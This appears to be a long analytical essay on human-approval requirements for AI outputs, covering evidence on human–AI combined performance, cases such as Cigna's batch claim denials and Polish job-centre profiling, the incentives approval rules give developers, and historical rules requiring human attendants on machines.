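To judge whether a review is worth having, the organisation has to look beyond the catch rate and compare three arrangements on similar cases: the AI alone, a person alone, and the AI with a person. Comparing the AI alone with the combination shows whether the reviewer helps, and the results for a person alone show whether the organisation should be using the AI at all.

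An approval system already logs the AI's original output and the final decision, which are most of the data needed to measure whether review works. A second review can score both without any AI output taking effect unchecked. The organisation can find out how well people decide on their own by hiding the AI's output on a random sample of cases.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which can give a different answer from judging it by accuracy. Suppose a clerk working without the AI gets 3% of claims wrong and spends half an hour on each claim, which costs $24.

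| 10,000 claims | Mistakes of both kinds | Loss from mistakes | Clerk's time | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 200 | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Clerk alone | 300 | $600,000 | $240,000 | $840,000 |
| AI with Reviewer A | 260 | $196,000 | $80,000 | $276,000 |
| AI with Reviewer B | 460 | $416,000 | $80,000 | $496,000 |

Reviewer A increases the number of mistakes but greatly reduces the total cost, because wrongful refusals cost little here. The AI with Reviewer B costs much less than the clerk alone but more than the AI alone. An insurer that compared only its new process with its old one would think Reviewer B was a success.

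### What the comparisons have found

The largest body of evidence suggests that this mistake is easy to make. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

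When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). For example, in one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people got 55% and the combination got 69%. With the same set-up for identifying birds, the AI again got 73%, but people got 81% and the combination got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

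In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as they do under an approval requirement. But the experiments varied widely, and they measured things like accuracy instead of weighing each kind of mistake by its harm. By a measure like accuracy, even Reviewer A would count as a loss. The comparison with the better performer is also slightly harsh, because the higher score in an experiment may be partly luck.

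The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People working with AI tended to do better than the better of the two alone when they got this feedback (*g* = 0.12) and worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. Still, they are a reason to tell reviewers which seeded errors they missed.

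Newer studies of generative AI show the same overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Results tended to be better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, rather than a person reading over a finished answer. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain in the data.

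There are exceptions. In the knee-scan study, clinicians with AI were more accurate than clinicians or the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, outperformed GPT-4o alone. They did almost as well with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored far lower than GPT-4o on its own. An organisation therefore can't use an AI's benchmark results to work out how well people will do with it.

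Models have improved a lot since most of these experiments, so AI probably now outperforms people on more tasks. If the pattern holds, reviewers will more often make ordinary decisions worse. But an average across experiments on hotel reviews, birds and X-rays is weak evidence about any particular claims department. The department would do better to run its own comparison.

### Judges and radiologists

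Researchers can run a randomised trial even where the law requires a person to decide, by choosing at random whether that person sees the AI's recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and describes it as probably the first to test risk scores with real judges. The software used a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. Judges saw the recommendation in a random half of cases.

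*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. Judges' decisions differed from the software's recommendation 30% of the time when they hadn't seen it and about 24% of the time when they had. So the software influenced some decisions, but it didn't detectably improve them. Following the software in every case would have given worse results than the judges' decisions, partly because it would have demanded bail from more people who would have behaved well without bail. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results.

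The trial's design also helps with selective labels. Nobody can know what the people who were given cash bail would have done without it. But the trial randomly selected which cases came with a recommendation, so the share of people who would have behaved well if released should be about the same in both groups. This unknown share cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The software never decided a case by itself, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower limits for how it would have compared with the judges.

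*Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial in Utah to estimate the results of all three arrangements directly. The estimates rely on the assumption that the researchers observed everything that systematically influenced both the judges' decisions and the outcomes. This is more plausible because the researchers had the information available to the judges, including the police's written grounds for the arrest.

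Agarwal and colleagues showed 227 radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI agreed with an expert panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' answers towards the AI's but didn't improve them on average, because the harm from uncertain predictions offset the benefit from confident ones. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never had, did improve their answers.

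Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the most a reviewer could add. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88. An organisation can make the same calculation before it redesigns a review. If an ideal combination would barely beat the AI alone, better screens and more training are unlikely to justify their cost.

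### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Most organisations don't run such comparisons, so outsiders look for signs of rubber-stamping instead. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated one of the best-known cases, at the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported that Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of acceptable tests and treatments and flagged any claim that didn't match. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

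Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The 1.2 seconds is an average, so doctors could have spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred, but only if they spent no time on the other 99. At that average, the two months of review would have taken about 100 hours, which isn't enough to open most of the files.

The speed is therefore strong evidence that doctors didn't examine most of the individual claims. If they signed everything they received, their catch rate was zero and the review protected nobody. The denials could still have been right, depending on the list. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that it simply identified claims the company had a right to deny.

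Appeals can't show how many denials were wrong either. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to the company, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for a different kind of denial. If patients had appealed 5% of the 300,000 denials and won 80% of those appeals, that would make 12,000 wrongful denials, or 4% of the total. The true share could be far higher, because nobody would have checked the other 285,000. The 80% rate may not apply to those, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. An independent doctor could have estimated the share of wrongful denials to within about five percentage points by reading 400 randomly chosen files.

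A long review isn't necessarily a good one. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing an AI's predictions made radiologists about 4% slower but no more accurate on average.

### The Polish clerks who rarely overrode the computer

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

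If the software put even 5% of people in the wrong group, the clerks officially corrected fewer than a fifth of those errors. But nobody has a reliable error rate for the software, partly because there was no agreed correct group for each person.

The low override rate doesn't show that the clerks trusted the software. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The override rate also missed some of the clerks' disagreement because, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, they worked around the software without openly correcting it. Clerks had to match people's spoken answers to fixed options, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work, so they could change the result by choosing a different option, without recording an override.

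These workarounds may have helped some people, but they left no record that anyone could check. More training on automation bias might have achieved little, since many clerks already doubted the software. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on reviewers' mental limitations and neglected the conditions they worked in. The government decided to scrap the system after Poland's constitutional court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use.

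### Figures to record

An organisation can judge a review from a few figures, preferably broken down by type of case. It should keep the raw counts as well as the percentages, because catching 3 of 5 seeded errors is much weaker evidence than catching 60 of 100.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What a bad result may mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's error rate before review | Blind second reviews of approved and rejected outputs | If it rises, the model has got worse or the cases have changed; if it falls a long way, the review may no longer be worth its cost |
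| Catch rate | Seeded errors, checked against real errors found later | If it falls, reviewers have less time, are searching less or face harder errors |
| False rejection rate | Second reviews of rejected outputs; known correct outputs | If it rises, reviewers are too ready to reject or can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones |
| Residual error rate | Second reviews of approved outputs; later outcomes | If it rises while the catch rate on seeded errors and the AI's error rate hold steady, the seeded errors no longer resemble the real ones |
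| Override rate, next to the AI's error rate | Review software | If it is far below the error rate, reviewers are missing most errors or fixing them off the record |
| Spread of review times, including batch approvals | Review software | If many approvals take less time than opening the file, nobody is examining those cases |
| Total harm with and without the reviewer | The AI's logged outputs and the final decisions, scored by the same second reviewers | If harm is higher with the reviewer, the organisation should redesign the review or consider ending it, unless it serves a purpose other than catching errors |

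## Whether approval rules push developers to improve their systems

An approval requirement adds a cost to every output. If a company can end the requirement by making its AI more accurate, the money it would save on reviews gives it a reason to improve the AI. If the requirement is permanent, the company pays for reviews anyway, and better AI saves it money only on the errors that reviewers would have missed.

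*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that reviewers' corrections can serve as training data, so reviews can also help developers improve a system. But the corrections become less reliable as the AI improves. If a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and mistakenly stops 1% of correct ones, a million outputs with a 2% error rate yield 12,000 real corrections and 9,800 false ones. At a 0.5% error rate, they yield only 3,000 real corrections and 9,950 false ones, so the developer would have to check the corrections before using them. The corrections also change nothing until someone retrains the model, and checks made after outputs take effect would supply the same data.

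### A million claims a year

Suppose a law requires the insurer from the earlier examples to have a clerk approve every claim that its software settles. The insurer built the software itself and settles a million claims a year. Each review costs $8, the clerk catches 60% of the errors, and each error that gets through causes a loss of $2,000. The insurer bears 10% of those losses and its customers bear the rest. The table leaves out wrongful refusals to keep the calculations short.

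| Software's error rate | Approval required? | Cost of reviews | Insurer's share of losses | Insurer's total cost | Customers' losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Yes | $8.0 million | $1.6 million | $9.6 million | $14.4 million |
| 0.5% | Yes | $8.0 million | $0.4 million | $8.4 million | $3.6 million |
| 0.5% | No | $0 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $9.0 million |
| 2% | No | $0 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $36.0 million |

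Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.5% is worth $1.2 million a year to the insurer if approval is permanent, and $8.6 million a year if the improvement ends the requirement. Suppose the improvement costs $5 million a year, because the insurer has to repeat much of the work whenever it changes models or sells new kinds of policy. The insurer will then invest only if the improvement ends the requirement. If the $5 million were a one-time cost, the insurer could recover it in about four years even under permanent approval.

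Even $1.2 million is probably too high, because reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If the clerk's catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, the improvement would be worth only $1 million.

The incentive is weaker when the insurer buys its software, because the developer gains from an improvement only by charging more for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits, but the supplier may spend too little because the firms don't pay it for the full benefit. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and Tsoy did not test it on real companies.

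In the insurance example, a developer that could charge the insurer half of the $8.6 million would earn $4.3 million, which is less than the improvement would cost. With two such customers, it would make a good profit. The prospect of ending approval is therefore least likely to motivate developers of specialised software with few buyers.

### Passing the test without improving

A company can also end the requirement by persuading the authority that its system has improved when it hasn't. It could choose easy test cases, tune the software to the test, or run several trials and report only the best one.

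If the insurer did this while its software still got 2% of claims wrong, its costs would fall from $9.6 million to $4 million, saving it $5.6 million a year without any spending on better software. Actually improving the software would save it $8.6 million but cost $5 million, for a net gain of $3.6 million. The insurer would therefore gain more by cheating, which would raise customers' losses from $14.4 million to $36 million.

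The result depends heavily on how much of the loss the insurer bears. The next table shows the insurer's yearly gain in each case, before subtracting the $5 million cost of real improvement.

| Insurer's share of losses | Real improvement, approval permanent | Real improvement ends approval | Passing the test without improving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 10% | $1.2 million | $8.6 million | $5.6 million |
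| 25% | $3.0 million | $9.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 50% | $6.0 million | $11.0 million | −$4.0 million |
| 100% | $12.0 million | $14.0 million | −$16.0 million |

Improving the software is a better choice than cheating once the insurer bears more than about 17% of the losses, and cheating loses money above 33%. Above about 42%, the insurer would improve its software even if approval were permanent.

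An authority could also raise the insurer's share of losses when approval ends. If the share rose from 10% to 30%, real improvement would still earn the insurer $1.6 million a year after costs, while cheating would lose it $2.4 million. But if the share rose above 46%, the insurer would do better to leave its software alone and keep paying the clerks.

These shares measure what the company actually pays, which can be less than what it legally owes. If customers notice or can prove only half of the errors, an insurer that is legally liable for all of them bears about half of the losses.

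### When the reviewer takes the blame

Adding a reviewer can reduce the developer's share of losses, because it gives people someone else to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator barely controlled it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the operator's expense.

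In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time, but was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver at the wheel had been glancing down. Within days the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

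Elish's example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, is closer to an approval requirement. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. The autopilot had worked correctly under the certification rules because it gave the pilots the specified time to take over. Most of the blame therefore fell on the pilots, although the manufacturer already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. If a regulator certifies an AI system on the condition that a person approves its outputs, the developer can likewise argue after an accident that the system worked and the reviewer failed.

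Operators don't always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the public heard about it. A person reviewing AI outputs is usually easier to blame, because the evidence of the error was often on the screen and looks obvious afterwards.

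Elish writes about public blame, not who pays damages. An employer generally has to pay for its employees' mistakes, so the clerk's approval wouldn't protect the insurer from a customer's claim, but it could help a software developer resist a claim from the insurer. In the EU, individuals harmed by faulty software may soon win claims against its developer more easily. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, under which courts can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim compensation under those rules, so they wouldn't help the insurer recover its own losses.

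### "Good enough with a human"

A reviewer can also lower the standard that the AI itself has to meet. Suppose a regulator accepts an error rate of about 0.8% for settled claims after review. Software that gets 2% of claims wrong meets that standard if a clerk catches 60% of the errors, so the developer doesn't have to cut the software's own error rate to 0.8%. But if the clerk catches only 10% of the errors, about 1.8% of the approved claims are wrong. A regulator can avoid this by also limiting the AI's own error rate. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the supplier out of the market.

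Companies can also use the reviewer as advertising. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" with greenwashing, because companies can use the phrase to make a system look safe without explaining what the person does or whether the person's involvement helps. They add that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have given companies another reason to claim human involvement, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. They analyse language and policy, and have no data on whether the phrase increases sales.

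Companies could easily let review become a formality, because customers can't tell a carefully checked output from a rubber-stamped one. A company that spends $8 on each review would struggle to charge more than a competitor that spends 80 cents and also claims to check carefully.

Bauer's solution is for a provider with good reviewers to guarantee its outputs by promising to pay the customer whenever an error gets through. If the AI gets 2% of outputs wrong and the provider pays $2,000 per error, the guarantee costs an average of $16 per output when reviewers catch 60% of the errors and $36 when they catch 10%. A provider with careless reviewers therefore can't match the offer cheaply. The guarantee also makes the provider bear more of the losses, which gives it a reason to improve the AI.

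The guarantee may have to exceed the loss. If each error costs a customer $2,000 but customers can prove only half of the errors, the provider must promise $4,000 for each proven one to compensate them fully on average. A court might treat that as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. English courts ask whether such a clause is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that courts would recognise an interest in real human oversight only where guarantees already helped customers identify providers that have it. If so, a market without guarantees might never develop them, and a temporary loss of insurance cover could end existing guarantees permanently.

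The case for guarantees is sound, but the prediction that markets will get stuck is much weaker. It depends on every contract promising the largest sum a court might enforce, and providers have an obvious reason to promise less. Courts might also find that the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight creates a legitimate interest, whatever the market does. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. Bauer also runs a compliance firm that could benefit from demand for proof of oversight.

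A guarantee is also worth only as much as the customer can collect. In a companion paper, *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), Bauer finds that insuring the guarantee makes it a better sign of quality only if the insurer audits the provider.

### Why an employer might want a less accurate AI

Even a company that bore all the losses might not want the most accurate AI, because people who work with it may stop making an effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who must decide whether a worker or an AI has the final say. The AI finds the employer's best option in a certain share of cases, at no extra cost. The worker can also investigate, which takes effort, but prefers some options for personal reasons. For instance, a truck driver might choose a route through a friend's town.

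The effect is large in the simplest version of the model. Suppose the worker's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the employer as the best one. Without AI, the worker investigates every case, and the employer gets 90% of the maximum value. Now the employer adds an AI that finds the best option in 40% of cases and gives it the final say. The worker's findings matter less, so the worker finds an answer in only 60% of cases. The AI settles 40% of all cases and the worker settles 36%, but in the other 24% neither has an answer. The employer gets about 72% of the maximum value, less than without AI. The employer is better off with the AI only if it finds the best option in more than about 89% of cases.

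Workers try harder when they have the final say, because their own findings count in every case. The employer should therefore leave the decision to a worker whose aims are close to the employer's and who tries much harder when given authority. If the AI is nearly perfect, or the worker's aims are very different from the employer's, the AI should decide. A permanent approval requirement removes this choice by always giving the person the final say.

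Athey and colleagues show that an employer who needs the worker's effort may deliberately limit the AI's accuracy. The employer may even choose an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations are so unattractive that the worker investigates to avoid following them. Such an employer would not pay a developer for better accuracy.

Their model doesn't fit approval perfectly. Its basic AI either finds the best option or recommends nothing, so the worker knows when the AI has failed, whereas a reviewer has to find errors among outputs that look normal.

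Organizations also have a better way to keep reviewers alert than buying a worse AI. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which a more reliable AI makes it more expensive to motivate people to check it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this happens with any payment based only on the accuracy of the final output. When the AI is almost always right, a reviewer who does nothing earns nearly as much as one who checks everything.

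They propose paying a bonus for catching seeded errors instead. Suppose checking an output as thoroughly as possible takes 50 cents' worth of a reviewer's effort. In a simple version of the model, an insurer that wanted a 60% catch rate would have to pay $30 per correct output if the AI got 2% of claims wrong, and $120 if it got 0.5% wrong. If it seeded errors in 5% of the claims and paid $12 for each one caught, it would spend an average of 36 cents per claim, however accurate the AI was. Real reviewers don't work only for bonuses, so the dollar figures aren't realistic, but the comparison shows why an employer doesn't need to choose a less accurate AI to keep reviewers attentive.

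### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the best-known test of whether better AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured this ability, so each had a correct answer. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

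Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised on 12 applications with feedback. The main results cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI given to recruiters | AI alone | Recruiters' correct decisions | How often they followed the AI | Time per application |
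| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
| "Bad" | 75% | About 75.5% | 53% | About 30 seconds |
| "Good" | 85% | About 74.5% | 74% | About 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | More than 99% | About 85% | 85% | About 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems spent less time and followed its advice more often, which supports the idea that people make less effort when the AI is more accurate. The evidence that recruiters with the better system made worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were, those with the worse system did better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06).

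Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Collins notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in several small ways, such as "very well" versus "well", any of which might have changed how people behaved. Collins is more confident about the results on time and effort.

Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have done about ten points better by accepting all its recommendations. The published figures imply that they corrected roughly half of its errors but rejected about a fifth of its correct recommendations. Carelessness can't explain those rejections, since a recruiter who had stopped checking would have accepted every recommendation and scored 85%.

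Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% did not measurably improve recruiters' final decisions. A recruitment firm that had to keep a person in charge would therefore have had no reason to pay a developer for the better system, while a firm that could let the AI decide would have gained about ten percentage points in accuracy. But the almost perfect AI did improve recruiters' decisions a lot, so a large enough improvement can be worth buying even under permanent approval.

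### The missing evidence on developers

The experiment studied recruiters, and the economic models predict what profit-maximising companies would do. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether approval requirements change how much developers spend on accuracy, or whether the prospect of ending a requirement makes them spend more.

Interviews show only that some people in industry expect approval requirements to end. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners interviewed described human review as the current default, and many expected a move towards monitoring. One, speaking about the energy industry, said companies could "incrementally release the human" as they became more confident in a system. Another worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, so a developer can't end the requirement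 by building a better system. Neither interview shows how much anyone spent on improving their systems.

Developers also have other reasons to improve their systems. A company that sells a general language model to millions of people is unlikely to plan it around one state's rule on prescriptions. Approval requirements probably have more influence on work specific to one use, such as connecting the model to patient records or testing it on local cases. A researcher could test this by comparing spending on that work, and the resulting error rates, before and after an authority announces what a company must do to have the approval requirement lifted. The company would have to share its internal records, because accuracy on a public benchmark would mostly reflect the general model.

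### Who gains from keeping or ending a requirement

Because the evidence is limited, the people who argue about an approval requirement have a lot of influence over its future, and many of them stand to gain or lose from the outcome.

Licensed professionals may keep work and income if the law reserves approval for them. A million ten-minute reviews a year provide about 95 full-time jobs. Their warnings may still be right, since they may also know the most about what can go wrong, but an authority should ask them for evidence that reviewers catch errors.

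Vendors of review software and auditing services also gain from approval rules. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI makes work cheaper to do, profits move to those who verify it and take responsibility for it. Large companies that already employ reviewers may also prefer a requirement that smaller competitors can't afford.

Officials have a reason to keep an approval requirement even if they earn nothing from it. If an official ends the requirement and an unreviewed prescription kills someone, everyone will know whose decision it was, but few people will connect the rule to the harm patients suffer while waiting for medicine. Keeping the requirement also lets the official blame the reviewer who signed off on a harmful prescription.

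Companies that pay for human reviews gain when the requirement ends, as do developers who want to sell fully automated systems. People who need quick decisions may gain too. The companies usually hold most of the data on how well their AI works, so those with the most to gain from ending a requirement may also supply most of the evidence for ending it.

In the insurance example, customers want the insurer to improve its software, and a promise to end approval gets it to do so. Once the software has improved, though, customers are better off if the authority breaks its promise. Ending approval would save the insurer $7.4 million a year but raise customers' losses from $3.6 million to $9 million. Customers, clerks and cautious officials would then all have reasons to keep the reviews. If the insurer expects the authority to give in to them, it won't spend the $5 million to improve the software.

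## How earlier rules requiring a human attendant ended or lasted

If workers, customers and cautious officials can all gain from keeping an approval requirement, some requirements are likely to remain after the reasons for them are gone. Earlier rules requiring a person to attend a machine give some evidence of how often that happens. The comparison is loose because most of these attendants watched or helped the machine rather than approving its outputs one by one. The closest match is the physician who confirms a computer's reading of a heart tracing.

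### A person walking ahead of the engine

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to run a self-propelled road vehicle. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, help with horses and signal the driver to stop. This kept the vehicle to a walking pace. The Act also set speed limits of 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, according to Grace's Guide's *1865 Locomotive Act*. Most of the vehicles were heavy steam engines, and they shared the roads with many horses.

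In 1878 Parliament cut the distance the attendant had to walk ahead of a vehicle in England to 20 yards and dropped the flag from the text of the law. It still required the attendant to walk ahead and help with horses. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from these restrictions.

Horses still filled British roads in 1896, although people often cite the Act as a rule that outlived its reason. The vehicles, however, had changed. French and German makers had developed light cars, and British enthusiasts and investors wanted to build and drive them. These cars began to reach Britain only in the mid-1890s, so the rule held them back for two or three years. It may have done more harm earlier by discouraging British inventors from building light vehicles, but nobody can know how many they would have built without it.

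Heavy vehicles did not get the same relief. In 1916 a barrister writing in Commercial Motor still listed the 1865 Act among the main laws on vehicles that weighed more than five tons or pulled more than one trailer. Parliament had amended these laws so often that the barrister had to keep checking which sections were still in force.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire and the boiler. Diesels have neither, and American railroads ran their first ones in the early 1930s with only an engineer in the cab. *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* (Horowitz, 1960) recounts how firemen later came to be required. In 1935 the firemen's union threatened to strike against one railroad and won a place for firemen on its diesel passenger trains. A national agreement in February 1937 extended the requirement to main-line passenger diesels and to all other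 locomotives with more than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels, which included most diesels then in use.

The railroads expected the agreement to cost about $445,000 a year, and the union expected it to create about 700 jobs. By 1958, when diesels had replaced steam almost everywhere, some 32,000 firemen worked on diesel freight and yard engines, at a cost of just over $200 million a year. The cost of requiring human approval of AI outputs could grow in the same way if an organisation adopts the requirement when its system produces only a few outputs a day and the volume later rises.

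Canada dealt with the question first. A royal commission under R.L. Kellock reported in 1957 on the Canadian Pacific Railway and took the union's reasons one at a time:

- **Lookout.** Freight trains already carried a trainman on the fireman's side of the cab, and passenger trains managed with two people.
- **Repairs.** Crews carried no repair tools, and the engineer would seldom have to stop the train to reset an alarm.
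- **Illness.** If the engineer collapsed, the trainman could stop the train. Some locomotives also had a dead-man control, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

The commission also found no safety reason for the 90,000-pound threshold. One railway in Quebec already ran 357 miles without any firemen.

The commission then endorsed the company's plan for the 2,475 firemen affected. Those hired before April 1953 would keep their jobs until they left, retired or were promoted. The company would offer other work to those hired in the next three years, and would give anyone hired later only a preference over outside applicants. The union rejected the plan and went on strike in May 1958. The other rail unions gave little support, and the firemen's union gave in after three days.

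In the United States the dispute lasted much longer. A presidential commission found in 1962 that freight and yard engines rarely needed a fireman. The next year, with a national strike looming, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 88-108* (1963) sent the dispute to arbitration. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel that later advised the president on the same dispute, called it the country's first compulsory arbitration law.

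The arbitrators rejected the charge that firemen were paid to do nothing, but found that they did too little useful work to justify a general rule requiring them. Railroads could stop using firemen on about 90% of freight and yard crews, and the union could choose which 10% kept them, based on safety or workload. The D.C. Circuit explains in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969) that a railroad had to fit a yard engine with a working dead-man control before running it without a fireman.

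Congress had limited the award to two years. When it expired in 1966, the union and the railroads went to court over which rules applied. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Leventhal, agreed with a lower court that the work rules had not gone back to those of 1963, and the cut in firemen outlasted the award.

By 1970 the railroads had eliminated 18,000 firemen's jobs, and the union wanted many of them back. The union presented statistics linking the cuts to a rise in accidents, and the railroads presented their own to argue that there was little or no connection. Emergency Board No. 177 did not find the union's new evidence compelling, and noted that the neutral members of every earlier board had seen no need for firemen on freight and yard diesels except in rare conditions. The railroads estimated that restoring all 18,000 jobs would cost $233 million a year. The board proposed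 that railroads hire no new firemen, protect the about 20,000 who remained, and let the job disappear as people left.

In August 1985, facing another strike threat, President Reagan appointed Emergency Board No. 208. It too concluded that diesel trains could run safely without firemen, and recommended ending the last 5,000 or so jobs by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. An agreement that autumn put the recommendation into effect, 48 years after the national agreement of 1937.

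### The two-person train crew

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, partly through deals with the unions. *Railroad Union Agrees to Smaller Crews* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) describes one deal that let Burlington Northern run some trains with a conductor and no brakemen. No federal rule set a minimum crew size until 2024, when the Federal Railroad Administration required most trains to have at least two crew members.

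The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began to consider a rule on crew size after a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 and killed 47 people. It proposed a rule in 2016, though it admitted having no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 for lack of such data, but a court struck down the withdrawal, partly because the FRA had also tried to block state crew rules without a safety justification. The FRA based its 2024 rule on research into how crews work together, longer trains, uncertainty about new train-control technology, and a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. It received about 13,500 public comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour.

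On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The majority thought that a safety regulator did not have to wait for enough crashes to prove its case. The dissenting judge objected that the FRA had not named any accident it attributed to a one-person crew, and had left the extra labour out of its estimate of the rule's cost.

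The Lac-Mégantic derailment doesn't settle whether trains need a second crew member. In 2019 the FRA blamed it on a crew member's failure to follow the rules, not on the lack of a colleague, but a colleague might have noticed the failure.

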